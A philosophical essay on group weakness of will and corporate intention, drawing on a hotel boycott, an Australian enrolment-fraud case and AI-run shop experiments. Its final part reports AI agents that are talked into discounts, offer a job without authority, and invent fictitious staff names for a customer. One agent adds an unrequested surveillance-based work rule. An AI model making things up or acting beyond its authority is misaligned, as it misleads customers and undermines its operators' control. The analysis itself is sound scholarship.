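Akrasia is the failure to do what one's own judgment requires. Aristotle compared the akratic person to a city that has excellent laws but doesn't apply them. In *Akrasia, collective and individual* (2003), Pettit uses a similar comparison to ask when a group can be akratic. On his definition, an agent is akratic if its beliefs, desires, judgments or intentions require a certain response and it fails to respond that way, though nothing abnormal hinders it. He thinks a group can be akratic only if its members are integrated into a single agent, because only such a group claims a unity that it might fail to achieve. This excludes mere collections of people and groups that only add up their members' views.

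Suppose a hotel company has three directors. In January they adopt a policy of leaving any association that pressures suppliers. Directors A and B vote for it, and C votes against. In June they vote on whether the Portland association pressures suppliers. A and C think it does, but B doesn't. The two votes commit the company to leaving, yet only A wants to leave, because B thinks the association has done nothing wrong and C doesn't mind the pressure. If B and C keep putting off the resignation letter, the company fails to do what its own decisions require.

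This failure needn't involve any weakness in B or C, since both may sincerely think leaving would be a mistake. Pettit says that members' virtues are as likely as their vices to make them resist what the group requires.

Silver (2024), in *Corporate Weakness of Will*, thinks this covers too few cases. He also doubts that a group is weak-willed when individuals act on their own motives against its decisions. This objection seems right about a purchasing agent with a grudge but less convincing about B and C, because if the people whose job is to act for the company won't sign the letter, the company has nobody else to act through. Silver adds that Pettit's definition would count compulsive behaviour as akratic, but Pettit answers this by treating ineradicable compulsions as abnormal conditions.

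Silver thinks companies are more often weak through habit. He imagines a furniture firm, Chairs 4 All, that promises in a new mission statement to make diversity in hiring one of its highest priorities. Seven years later its record has not improved, and it is less diverse than 90 per cent of similar firms. Some of its managers may be prejudiced, but much of the failure may come from staff who go on hiring as they always have, because nobody has done enough to change the firm's routines. Such staff haven't gone rogue, because they are still acting for the reasons that led the firm to set up those routines.

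A hotel chain could fail in the same way. Its head office might announce that hotels must buy only on price, quality and service, while purchasing agents keep pressing suppliers to support local causes, as their predecessors taught them to. If nobody retrains the agents or checks their orders, the chain has failed to act on its own policy, even though no agent meant to defy it.

French thought companies were less prone to weakness of will than people, because we can design their decision structures to override human weakness. Silver replies that we could perhaps do this but have barely begun. Western's Portland hotel illustrates his point well, since one man chose all the suppliers and apparently only his manager's instructions protected them from his temper.

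List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, offers another way to tell a group's act from a member's. He thinks a group controls what it does only if its intentional state makes the difference to what happens. Otherwise the event is like a reflex or a spasm in a person. By this test, a threat an agent makes out of spite and against orders looks more like a spasm than something Western chose to do. But Western may still have chosen to leave him unsupervised. List also holds individuals responsible for what they knowingly and voluntarily contribute to a group's acts, including by authorizing them and by designing the group's structure. So whoever gave one man unchecked control over suppliers might share some of the blame with him.

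### What would tell us whose failure it was

Silver suggests judging a company's sincerity by whether it usually does what it says and whether the misconduct fits its evident strategy. To separate weakness from accident, he would consider how often the lapses happen and how much is at stake. For a case like Western's, we can turn this into four questions:

- Who knew? An employee who hides his conduct from his superiors is probably breaching a policy that they still hold. If they knew and did nothing, the failure is at least partly the company's.
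- Did anyone correct it? A company that withdraws the threat and disciplines the employee is acting on its policy. One that merely repeats the policy may be too weak to carry it out.
- Did anyone reward it? Bonuses or promotions for pressuring suppliers would suggest that the company's real policy was to pressure them.
- Did it recur? One angry threat may be one man's breach, but similar conduct by several employees over months needs another explanation.

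The manager and his assistant evidently knew about the boycott, since they told the purchasing agent to stay out of it. That doesn't show they knew about the agent's threat, and the judges don't mention when anyone above him found out. The judges remark that senior officials have generally taken part in Sherman Act violations or at least become aware of them, but this generalization doesn't establish what Western's president knew. The manager was also charged but was acquitted, which is slight evidence in his favour because it shows only that prosecutors failed to prove his guilt.

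The two instructions were attempts to prevent a breach, but by his own account the agent made the threat anyway. We don't know why he was told twice. If he had ignored the first instruction, the second shows that his superiors took the policy seriously, but also that they had learned that telling him didn't work. The judges don't mention anyone withdrawing the threat, apologizing to the supplier, or disciplining the agent. They don't describe any checks on his orders either, and they evidently thought Western had done too little to enforce its instructions.

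The judgment contains nothing about the agent's pay or later career, so we can't tell whether anyone rewarded him. Western stood to gain if suppliers helped pay for attracting conventions, but a benefit to the company is not a reward to the agent. It would matter a great deal if, for example, the hotel had judged his performance partly by how many suppliers paid.

The agent admitted to threatening one supplier. Suppliers also testified that two other former employees of Western, one of them its chef, had made remarks indicating that the hotel would not deal with suppliers who failed to pay. It is unlikely that all three had private grudges, so this testimony is the best evidence against blaming everything on one man's temper. It isn't conclusive, because neither of the two testified at the trial, and the judges considered the chef's remark relatively innocuous. We also don't know how many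 suppliers lost orders, or whether the pressure continued after the agent's threat.

If the policy his superiors described was real, the agent breached it. Western probably also failed to act on it, because it left him in sole charge of choosing suppliers after two warnings. Both can be true, since an organization's weakness can give an employee the opportunity to misbehave. It is harder to judge whether the policy was real. The judges found clear evidence that the hotels, including Western, had agreed to favour suppliers who paid, but they don't identify who made this agreement for Western. If it was the manager or someone above him, the agent was carrying out the hotel's real policy when he threatened the supplier, whatever his superiors had told him and however angry he was.

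## A college that changed its enrolment procedure: reading intention from practice

Western could try to blame its purchasing agent in Portland because he had threatened a supplier against instructions. The managers of Captain Cook College, an Australian company that sold vocational courses, acted within their authority when they revised its enrolment procedure in September 2015. Thousands of people then ended up owing the government money for online courses they never opened. In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia held that the college, whose legal name was Productivity Partners, had acted unconscionably. The college denied intending that unsuitable people should enrol or that anyone should mislead them. To assess that denial, we need to know how much we can infer about a company's intentions from its procedures.

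### The safeguards

Under a federal loan scheme, the government paid a student's fees directly to the college. A whole course could cost $20,000. The student owed the government the fees plus a 20 per cent loan charge, and repaid this debt through the tax system once she earned about $54,000 a year. Each unit of a course had a census date two weeks after the unit began. A student who withdrew by then owed nothing for that unit, but one who was still enrolled afterwards owed the money even if she never studied.

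The college never met its online students. Outside sales agents recruited more than 90 per cent of its students and earned a fifth of the course fee when a student passed the census dates. An agent could therefore make money by signing up someone who read poorly, had no computer, or didn't realize she was taking on a debt.

The college had two safeguards against this. About 48 hours after someone applied, when the agent was no longer with her, an employee rang to check that she understood the cost and could do the course. Staff then monitored whether she logged in. If she didn't, and they couldn't reach her, they withdrew her before the first census date.

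Enrolments fell from April 2015. Agents complained that the process was "convoluted and difficult" and sent students to other colleges. On 7 September the college stopped ringing applicants and let the agent ring instead, with the applicant present. It also stopped withdrawing students it couldn't reach.

The managers had good evidence of what would happen. Another company, Sero Learning, ran an online campus for the college without these withdrawals. An investigation in late 2014 found that about 85 per cent of the Sero students who passed their census date had never logged in. The college's chief executive, Cook, told a meeting that Sero was simply processing students regardless. In May 2015 the college's own figures showed that about half of the students its agents recruited were gone before the first census date, largely because staff had withdrawn them. One manager wrote to Cook in August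 urging him to keep both safeguards. The next day, a slide at an internal meeting referred to "unnecessary barriers" to enrolment.

### The results

The High Court's judgment compares the ten months before the change with the three months or so after it:

| | Nov 2014 to 6 Sept 2015 | 7 Sept to 18 Dec 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments that continued past the first census date | 806 | 6,032 |
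| Share of these with no log-in | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Share of these with no unit completed | 81.9% | 98.9% |
| Fees claimed and kept | $7.4 million | $54.2 million |

Enrolments that passed the census date without a single log-in rose from about 225 to about 5,200. Those with at least one log-in also rose, from about 580 to about 810, so the easier procedure attracted some people who looked at their course. But enrolments that led to at least one completed unit fell from about 146 to about 66. The college's monthly revenue rose from $326,125 in August to $18.9 million in December, and its monthly profit rose from $138,458 to $1.7 million.

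In December the government capped the loans that colleges could issue, and Captain Cook stopped enrolling online students. The college continued claiming fees until September 2016 for those already enrolled.

### What the judges decided about intention

The Australian Consumer Law forbids business conduct that is unconscionable "in all the circumstances". The ban can cover a system of conduct, even if nobody identifies a particular victim. The college argued that it couldn't breach the law by making its agents' misconduct harder to detect, unless it intended the misconduct to occur.

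In a joint opinion, Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot rejected this argument. Judges may consider whatever was reasonably foreseeable at the time, so the regulator didn't have to prove that the college wanted agents to mislead anyone. Misconduct was also more than a risk, since the college knew that it was common. But the judges accepted that there is a real difference between intending agents to misbehave and intending more students to stay past the census date while knowing that some agents misbehave. They relied on findings that the college intended to regain its market share and took advantage of the people its agents had misled, but they didn't find that it intended the agents to mislead them.

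Justice Gordon went further and called the college's denial unsustainable. She said the college had foreseen and intended the consequences of the change, including the large number of students who never logged in. She inferred this from the design of the procedure, citing a model by the legal scholar Elise Bant. In *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, an email to other legal scholars, Bant (2024) names Justice Edelman as the other judge who used her model, and suggests that their reasoning arguably extends to civil and criminal law generally. But she attributes this reasoning to only two of the seven judges, and the regulator in this civil case didn't allege dishonesty, so we can't cite the case as a ruling that a company's procedures always prove its intentions.

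Blake Wills, who was chief operating officer of the college's parent company, Site, argued that he couldn't be liable for taking part unless he knew the conduct was unconscionable. The judges held that he only had to know the essential facts that made it unconscionable, and he had known about the Sero results since December 2014. According to the High Court of Australia's summary, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission & Ors* (2024), Site was liable because his knowledge and conduct counted as Site's. Level 27 Chambers' *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Productivity Partners Pty Ltd* (2025) records that the trial judge later imposed a $400,000 penalty on Wills and disqualified him for three years.

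### What was the procedure for?

In *'Systems Intentionality'*, Bant (2024) sets out a model of the same name, in which a company's "de facto systems of conduct, policies and practices" show what it knows and intends. "De facto" means that the system that matters is the one people at the company actually use, even if it differs from the manual.

Justice Gordon explains how to apply the model. A system coordinates steps towards an end, so we can infer the end from the steps. Some systems also presuppose knowledge. If a business can make money only by exploiting vulnerable customers, whoever set it up presumably knew that such customers existed. Evidence about a system can come from inside the company, such as scripts, audits and rules about pay and promotion. It can also come from outside, as when the same kind of customer keeps suffering the same harm.

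The college's two changes don't support the inference equally well. Having the agent make the phone call might have suited a keen student, who no longer had to wait two days for the college to ring. A manager could honestly have thought the old call was a nuisance, though the new arrangement also let the agent hear the answers.

Ending the withdrawals is much harder to explain this way. The college had only ever withdrawn people who didn't log in and whom staff couldn't reach, so a keen student would never have noticed the change. It could only keep unreachable people enrolled until the college could claim their fees, and we can see that without knowing what Cook was thinking. The change worked, since about 85 per cent of the fees claimed for the new enrolments were for enrolments with no log-in.

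On Bratman's theory, the college also had an institutional intention to leave these people enrolled. Managers with the authority to decide the matter had done so, and staff followed the new procedure without reconsidering it for each student. Bant adds a way of investigating cases in which nobody recorded the decision or its purpose. She also makes it harder for companies to excuse wrongdoing by blaming their systems. According to *Corporate evil a story of systems and silences*, companies often describe even very serious and repeated wrongdoing as "a problem with the system", as though they had no part in creating that system.

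### When practice outweighs a written policy

The college could point to many rules in its defence. Its contracts required agents to sell fairly and give accurate information. Agents had to sit through a training presentation and take a quiz. The college kept registers of complaints, dismissed some agents for misconduct, and reversed enrolments when it thought an agent had misbehaved. Two weeks after the change, Cook wrote that the college was "taking what we believe are the necessary precautions".

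The judges in the first appeal found that these precautions weren't enough to protect students. They found no evidence that any officer of the college believed the precautions were enough, and found that the college could have had no basis for believing it. The college had removed the safeguards that had a proven effect.

Section 12.3 of Australia's Criminal Code deals with a similar conflict between rules and practice. It applies to crimes, so it played no part in the college's case. It attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" an offence. A prosecutor can establish authorisation or permission by proving what the board or a senior manager did, by proving that the company had a corporate culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or by proving that it failed to maintain a culture that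 required people to obey the law. The section defines corporate culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company or in the relevant part of it.

Because this definition includes practices as well as policies, a company can't prove what it intends just by producing its handbook. Suppose a haulage firm's handbook forbids drivers to exceed the legal limit on driving hours. The firm's dispatchers set routes that nobody can finish within the limit, and drivers who arrive late lose their bonuses. When one driver stops because he has reached the limit, his manager reprimands him for the late delivery. The people who run the firm are treating the timetable as the standard and the handbook as an obstacle to meeting it. A driver who exceeds the limit to arrive on time is therefore doing what the firm expects, even though he is breaching its written policy.

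Under the section, it also matters whether the offender reasonably expected a senior manager to approve. The haulage driver could reasonably expect approval, but the purchasing agent in Portland could not, unless his manager did not mean the two warnings.

The college is a less clear case than the haulage firm, because it did enforce some of its rules. Agents who broke its policy of honest selling could lose their contracts. But the college paid commission on every student who passed a census date, and it removed its safeguards against dishonest agents when it began losing business because of them. Its practice shows how little it was willing to give up for honest selling, which nobody could have learned from its contracts.

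The last way of proving fault under section 12.3 is to show that a company failed to build a law-abiding culture. Such a failure may be only careless, and carelessness is not usually a way of intending something. This part of the section is therefore easier to defend as a rule about when to hold companies responsible than as an account of what they intend. The Australian Law Reform Commission reported in 2020 that prosecutors had rarely relied on the corporate culture provisions and that courts had hardly considered them. One reason is that Parliament has excluded the provisions from many of the statutes that prosecutors use against companies.

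### When a side effect becomes part of the plan

Systems often have results that nobody chose. Suppose the kitchenware shop's website adds £3 for gift wrapping to every order because the designer left a box ticked by mistake. In the first week, the owner doesn't know about the charge. It is part of her system, but it would be silly to infer that she intends to overcharge customers.

In the second week, customers complain that they never wanted wrapping. If the owner leaves the box ticked because she is busy, she accepts that some people will pay by mistake, but she isn't aiming for that. Then the designer offers to fix the page for free, and she refuses because she has come to rely on the income. The mistaken payments are now part of how she means to make money.

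The planning theory explains the difference. Someone who intends a result has a problem to solve if it stops happening, while someone who merely accepts it can let it go. The man who pumps poisoned water into a house knows he is poisoning the people inside, but he wouldn't look for more poison if the water turned out to be clean. A person can therefore know that a result is inevitable without intending it, so Justice Gordon's argument would be weak if it relied only on the college's foresight.

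She has a better argument. Agents were losing commission because so many of the people they recruited didn't stay past the census date. To win the agents back, the college needed more recruits to stay. When too few did, it treated this as a problem and looked for a solution, which is how the planning theory says people behave towards a result they intend.

The college didn't need agents to lie, and it sometimes punished them for it. If all of its new students had been diligent, it would have earned the same fees with fewer complaints. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that the college intended unreachable people to stay enrolled, and that it at least accepted that agents had misled many of them. These people also ended up with debts, and the college knew it couldn't claim their fees unless they did. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot distinguished what the college intended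 from what it accepted in roughly the same way.

The college is harder to excuse because of what it did later. Keeping a system is weak evidence of intention if its managers haven't had time to understand its results or have no better system available. The college had neither excuse for long. It already had the Sero figures, it could see its own revenue more than triple from August to September, and it could have gone back to the old procedure at any time. Its courses had between two and four units, each with its own census date, so it had further chances to withdraw inactive students before they owed more. It went on claiming the fees after 18 December, when it was no longer enrolling anyone and so could no longer say that it was making enrolment easier.

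The trial judge said that the case would have been quite different if the college had been trying to protect people from its agents and had misjudged how to do it. A college like that would presumably have been alarmed by the September figures. French's principle of responsive adjustment also implies that we should look at what an organization does once it knows about the harm. By that standard, reversing a few enrolments was a poor response, because the same procedure would produce more like them the next week. In an article for ANZSOG, a school of government, Bant argues that a delinquent company can't reform just by replacing its board. It also has to change its systems and set up ways to audit them and correct mistakes. If new managers had taken over in October and kept the procedure, the college's policy would not have changed.

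### Do systems have purposes of their own?

Lawyers have other ways to identify a company's state of mind. Leow (2023), in *Meridian, allocated powers, and systems intentionality compared*, compares Bant's model with two of them. In *Meridian*, a 1995 decision, the judges asked whose knowledge a particular statute was meant to treat as the company's. The allocated powers approach looks, broadly, for the people to whom the company gave the power to act. Both approaches start with people, and a critic could say that the college's case needed nothing more. Cook knew about the Sero results and led the management that made the change. The judges in the college's case attributed Wills's knowledge to Site without studying Site's systems.

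The model is harder to apply when knowledge is scattered. If one employee set the commission, another saw who logged in, and a third claimed the fees, and none of them knew what the others knew, the college would still collect money from people who never study. But it is doubtful that the college would intend to, since nobody chose this result or would try to restore it if it stopped. It seems more accurate to blame such an organization for having no way to notice what it was doing. The model is most convincing when an organization's own procedures bring the results to somebody who can change them, as they did at the college.

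Another difficulty is how the system relates to the intention. In a passage that Justice Gordon quotes, Bant says that a system both "reveals" a company's intention and "embodies or instantiates" it. If the system only reveals the intention, it is evidence that other evidence can outweigh. If it embodies the intention, it is harder to explain how a company's system could fail to do what the company meant it to do. Danley's objection to French led to a similar problem, because we can't use a decision structure that merely records what happens to identify when something has gone wrong.

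Bant could reply that a system embodies the end it was designed for, which may differ from its results, so the view allows for honest mistakes. But to find out what that end was, we often have to read the designers' emails and slides. An individualist such as Velasquez would then say that we have discovered the intentions of Cook and his colleagues, and that "the college intended" is just a way of summarizing them. This objection has some force at the college, but less when the designers have left and their successors keep the system for its results, since the purpose that explains the system may no longer be the one its designers had.

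Bant doesn't think it matters if a machine carries out some of the steps. In the ANZSOG article she compares a company's system to a cake recipe, and says that using a food processor for one stage makes no difference to whether we can work out her state of mind from what she does. Justice Gordon likewise counts the default settings of automated programs as evidence of a company's system. If the college had used software to withdraw inactive students and a manager had switched it off, we could infer as much about the college's intention from that setting as from an instruction to staff to stop withdrawing people. But a cook knows what a food processor will do to the butter, so the comparison works less well if a company installs a program whose decisions it can't predict, at least until somebody has seen the results and decided to keep using it.

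## Anthropic's AI-run shop: whether prompts and procedures are intentions

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put one of its own models in charge of a shop in its San Francisco office, without knowing how the model would run it. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payments. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, wanted to find out how well a model could manage a business for weeks with little help from people. Anthropic's June 2025 report, *Project Vend*, covers about a month of trading.

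The shopkeeper was an AI agent nicknamed Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt over Slack with customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees. According to the part of its system prompt that Anthropic published, Claudius owned a vending machine, its task was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also included its name, email address and starting balance, a note that Andon Labs could restock the machine for an hourly fee, and a warning not to order far more than the machine and storeroom could hold.

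The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which had become a craze in the office, for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted, and it gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99 per cent of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

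### A manager for the shopkeeper

*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December report on the second phase, describes a more successful business. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, with revised instructions and better tools. For example, it could always see what it had paid for each item in stock. The shop expanded to New York and London, and money-losing weeks became rare.

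Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, to set targets, press Claudius to meet them, and curb its habit of handing out discounts. In one message, Seymour gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 so far, and put the gap at $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low. Under the heading "Key Rules", it added that all financial decisions needed the CEO's approval and that nothing could sell at a margin below 50 per cent, so an item that cost the shop $15 would have to sell for at least $30.

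After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though the shop earned nothing from those sales. Anthropic suspects the business may have made money despite Seymour's management.

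A third agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. Anthropic thinks Clothius did well partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Anthropic also required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before replying to requests for new products. In the first phase, Claudius had often replied straight away with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Under the new procedure, prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among its most effective changes.

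We can't tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic altered the models, tools, instructions and roles over the same months, and its employees also grew tired of pestering Claudius for discounts. But we can still apply the test we used for the driver separately to the prompt, the manager's role and the procedure. For each, we ask whether the shop treated the matter as settled, ruled out conflicting options, looked for ways to carry it out, resisted reopening the question and acted accordingly.

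### "Generate profits"

Much of a system prompt describes the model's situation, which can't express an intention. Claudius's prompt gave the machine's address, for example. It also described Claudius's messages as email, which wasn't quite true, since they went through Slack. Only the instructions could express intentions, and the main one was to make a profit.

Claudius looked for means to that end. It found suppliers for unusual requests, including two that sold a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, and announced a pre-order service for special items after an employee suggested the idea. It also monitored its stock and reordered products when they ran low. Nothing suggests that it ever debated whether to make money. But the instruction did little to rule out conflicting options, since Claudius sold some goods below cost and gave others away. It raised a price because of high demand only once,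 when a piece of fruit went from $2.50 to $2.95.

Stability is harder to assess. The instruction was stable in the sense that no customer could edit the prompt, but a customer only had to ask for a discount and Claudius would act as though the instruction weren't there.

The instruction is also as vague as Gulf's profit policy, since a shopkeeper can defend almost any discount as good for business in the long run. If the prompt had included a rule against selling below cost, we could say exactly when Claudius departed from its instructions. But the prompt gave the shop a goal and settled very few of the questions that came up in running it.

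### What the manager's role settled

Anthropic describes Seymour's role but does not reproduce the role specification, so we have to judge the specification by its purpose and effects. One effect was to settle who decides, and in that respect the specification was more like one of Bratman's rules of procedure than a refund policy.

Claudius generally took its requests to Seymour, who must have ruled on roughly 900 of them if it refused about 100. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines at several companies, describes similar behavior. In one deployment, two agents ran daily operations under a CEO agent for months, and Andon Labs never saw either try to overrule or sidestep the CEO. So the question of who was in charge seems to have been settled, and the answer guided what the agents did.

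Other incidents make the arrangement look less secure. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to recruit that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It mentioned that hiring would need the CEO's approval anyway only after somebody told it that it had no authority to hire. A person with a policy of asking first would have thought of the approval before offering a wage. During a vote on what to call the CEO agent, staff persuaded Claudius that an employee named Mihir had been elected as the actual CEO, and Anthropic's staff had to restore Seymour to the post.

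Seymour's role was much less definite about what to approve. Anthropic wanted a stricter shop, but Seymour approved nearly nine in ten requests for leniency, so Claudius could follow the approval rule perfectly while the shop gave its revenue away. Like the driver with an emergency every morning, a manager who finds reasons to be lenient that often doesn't have much of a policy, even if each approval might look like an exception for a particular customer.

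A description of roles can also be entirely made up. On another of Andon Labs' machines, an agent told a customer that a pricing lead, a procurement specialist, a compliance officer and a business analyst shared the work of setting prices, and that at least two of them reviewed every change. When asked who they were, it gave four names, but none of these people existed. French would look for a company's decisions in its organization chart and rules, but here an agent had made up both to satisfy a customer.

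### Research before quoting

The procedure for new products does better on the test than the profit goal or the manager's role. Under it, Claudius couldn't give a price on the spot and had to look up suppliers and delivery times. The higher prices and longer waits are what we would expect if Claudius was following the procedure, although better search tools must have helped too. Anthropic doesn't report customers talking Claudius out of the research, as they had talked it out of charging full price.

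One reason may be that the procedure is as definite as the seat-belt rule, since Claudius has either looked up the price or it hasn't. The procedure also applies early, before a customer has a quote to argue about. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which made it act more like a friend than a trader. A rule to find things out for the customer fits that tendency, unlike a rule against discounts.

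The agents now checked prices routinely, but their procedure did not require them to check the law. When an engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Seymour researched wholesale prices, proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, and was ready to go ahead. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan when another employee told them.

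We should also separate procedures an agent follows from controls that leave it no choice. Claudius could not pay for anything without a human. On one of Andon Labs' machines, people copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The agent placed no order, because a human had to approve the purchase. This control protected the business, but as with the driver's engine lock, we can't infer from it whether the agent had a policy of its own.

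### A policy kept in a file

An AI model doesn't remember one call when it handles the next, so the software around it has to supply whatever it needs, typically the system prompt, recent messages and perhaps some saved notes. Claudius kept notes because the full history of the shop would have been too long for it to process at once. So anything stable about its policy may have been in the text and not in Claudius. One could object that, unlike the driver, who carries her policy around with her, Claudius seems to receive a fresh order every time.

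I don't think rereading a policy is the same as reconsidering it. A clerk with a terrible memory might read the card by the till before every refund. He treats the matter as settled if he then follows the card and goes to find the cash, but not if he asks himself each time whether a thirty-day limit is a good idea. The same distinction applies to an agent, and we can look for it in the agent's logged reasoning. Organizations normally keep policies in a file. Nobody on the university's admissions staff needs to remember that tests count for 25 per cent, as long as they look it up.

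But somebody has to look it up, and Andon Market, a more recent business, shows what happens when nobody does. Andon Labs opened the shop in San Francisco in April 2026, with an AI agent called Luna as its manager. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's voice, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear.

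Luna also wrote an employee handbook, including an attendance policy. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further step. It had lost track of its own policy. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for the rules and assess whether the employee was still suitable, and Luna recommended letting the employee go. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* adds that Luna had first recommended a formal warning. People at Andon Labs reviewed the dismissal and carried it out.

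The software includes the system prompt in every call to the model, so the model always has it available but usually can't change it. Luna could change its handbook at any time, but could also go weeks without reading it. The handbook is therefore better evidence than a system prompt of what the shop had decided for itself, but worse evidence of what the shop would do.

The same point may explain Claudius's short-lived plan to drop discount codes. Claudius may have reconsidered when a customer asked for a code, or it may never have recorded the plan in its notes, in which case it didn't change its mind at all. Anthropic says learning and memory were serious problems in the first phase. We would need the notes from those few days to tell which happened, and only reconsidering would be anything like weakness of will.

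### What the owner wants and what the shop has settled on

Suppose a teacher runs a business game and tells one team to make as much money as it can. The team may adopt a policy of maximizing profit, but the teacher hasn't. She wants the students to learn something, and would be quite pleased if they went bankrupt and learned from it.

The people who wrote these agents' instructions were in a similar position. Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit, yet its founders say they aren't trying to build a chain of shops. One of them, Lukas Petersson, said it is fine for parts of the business to fail because the failures show how far off full automation is. So "make a profit" was a task that Andon Labs assigned, not a plain statement of what it most wanted. Whether the shop ever took up that task is a separate question. By August 2026 Andon Market had made sales but no profit, and a month later the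 headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described it as losing money fast. These losses don't prove that the shop had no intention of making a profit, since many shops that try to make one fail.

The best evidence comes from cases where the shop's rules differ from what the owner wants. In one case, described by Claw Times from an NBC News report, Luna saw in a security camera image that an employee was using a phone during a quiet hour, and it updated the handbook with a stricter rule. Petersson said this felt dystopian. Andon Labs evidently hadn't asked for the rule and didn't much like it, so the rule wasn't just a record of the owner's wishes. If Luna then enforced it, the shop had a phone policy of its own.

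Anthropic could also experiment by quietly deleting the sentence about profits from the prompt. If Claudius began giving everything away at the next call, the aim had existed only in Anthropic's text. If Claudius kept checking costs, Seymour kept rejecting prices below the margin, and both treated a week of losses as a problem to solve, then the shop had built the aim into its other plans. It wouldn't be enough for an agent to have copied the sentence into its notes, since that only moves the text to another file, and the agents would have to act on it even when a customer gave them a reason not to.

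Who notices a failure matters for the same reason. Claudius kept selling Coke Zero for $3 even after a customer pointed out that staff could take the same drink for free from the fridge beside it. Anthropic studied the losses and redesigned the shop. On this evidence, profit in the first phase was much more firmly Anthropic's aim for the shop than the shop's own aim. There is a stronger case for calling the research procedure the shop's own, even though Anthropic wrote that too, because Claudius used it to organize its work.

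### Can AI agents make up an institution?

Bratman explained institutional intentions in terms of people who have plans, share some of them, and hold each other to rules. By the second phase, the shop had three agents with different jobs, one of them in charge of the others' money. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs now runs whole shops and cafés with a lead agent over others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. We can ask whether such agents could replace the university's committee.

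There is a reasonable case that the agents could have intentions. Bratman's theory identifies an intention largely by what it does, and these agents set targets, divide work and ask each other for approval. When Seymour refused a request, it was applying a standard to another agent's conduct, which is roughly what Hart requires for the internal side of a rule. Christian List has compared AI systems with organizations because both can pursue goals without being human, and he suggests that either might bear responsibility under certain conditions. Someone who accepts that a company can have intentions without a mind can't consistently deny that Seymour has intentions just because it lacks a mind.

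A causal account of collective agency would instead have us interfere with the shop and see whether we predict the result better by treating the agents as one agent with one aim or by following each of them separately. If the shop has an aim, blocking one route to it should make the shop look for another. Anthropic's changes were close to such an experiment. After the new manager made discounts harder to get, refunds tripled and credits doubled. The aim that survived the interference seems to have been pleasing customers, though nobody had written that down as the shop's purpose.

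The rise in refunds doesn't show that the shop intended to be lenient. Refunds may have risen partly because the shop was selling more, and Anthropic gives no totals to compare. Even if leniency did shift from discounts to refunds, it might just be a tendency that each model picked up in training. To call it an aim of the shop, we would want logs in which an agent reasons that it can't give a discount and offers a refund instead. We would also want to know whether the agents did this together or each happened to be lenient.

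The last point is especially hard to settle because Claudius and Seymour ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is why they had many of the same blind spots. Both missed the problem with the onions, and Seymour usually agreed that a customer deserved a break. If the university replaced its five committee members with five copies of one model, gave them the same papers, and averaged their figures, the result would be close to what a single copy would have proposed. The averaging would no longer reconcile anything, and a vote among the copies would offer little protection against a mistake.

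Agents that share a model can still have different roles. People with the same training often think alike too, but they can disagree when they have different jobs and information. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests. Clothius did its own job well, whatever model it ran on. Copies of a model can probably cooperate as members of an institution, but they are poor at checking each other.

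Bratman's kernel of committed members is a bigger obstacle. When something went wrong, the people around the shop were often the ones who objected. One employee knew about the onion law, another told Claudius that it couldn't hire a guard, and Anthropic's staff put Seymour back in office. When Seymour and Claudius spent nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", neither told the other to get back to work, and Anthropic had to curb this by changing their prompts. Later models may correct each other more reliably than these 2025 ones, but Luna, which ran on the 2026 model Claude Sonnet 4.6, still needed Andon Labs to remind it to apply its own handbook. The employee quoted in Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) called his AI manager "a damn near non-entity".

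Perhaps, then, the kernel was human and the agents belonged to the penumbra. Bratman's construction would still work, but the intention would belong to a mixed organization of people and AI agents. Anthropic's staff were committed to a procedure in which Seymour set the rules, as they showed when they reinstated Seymour. The rule about a 50 per cent margin could be the shop's intention, as 25 per cent was the university's, because an accepted procedure produced it, whether or not Seymour intended anything. To be an intention, the rule would also have to shape what the shop did afterwards. Anthropic doesn't report how often prices fell below that margin, though it does mention some branded hats that sold very cheaply for reasons it couldn't work out.

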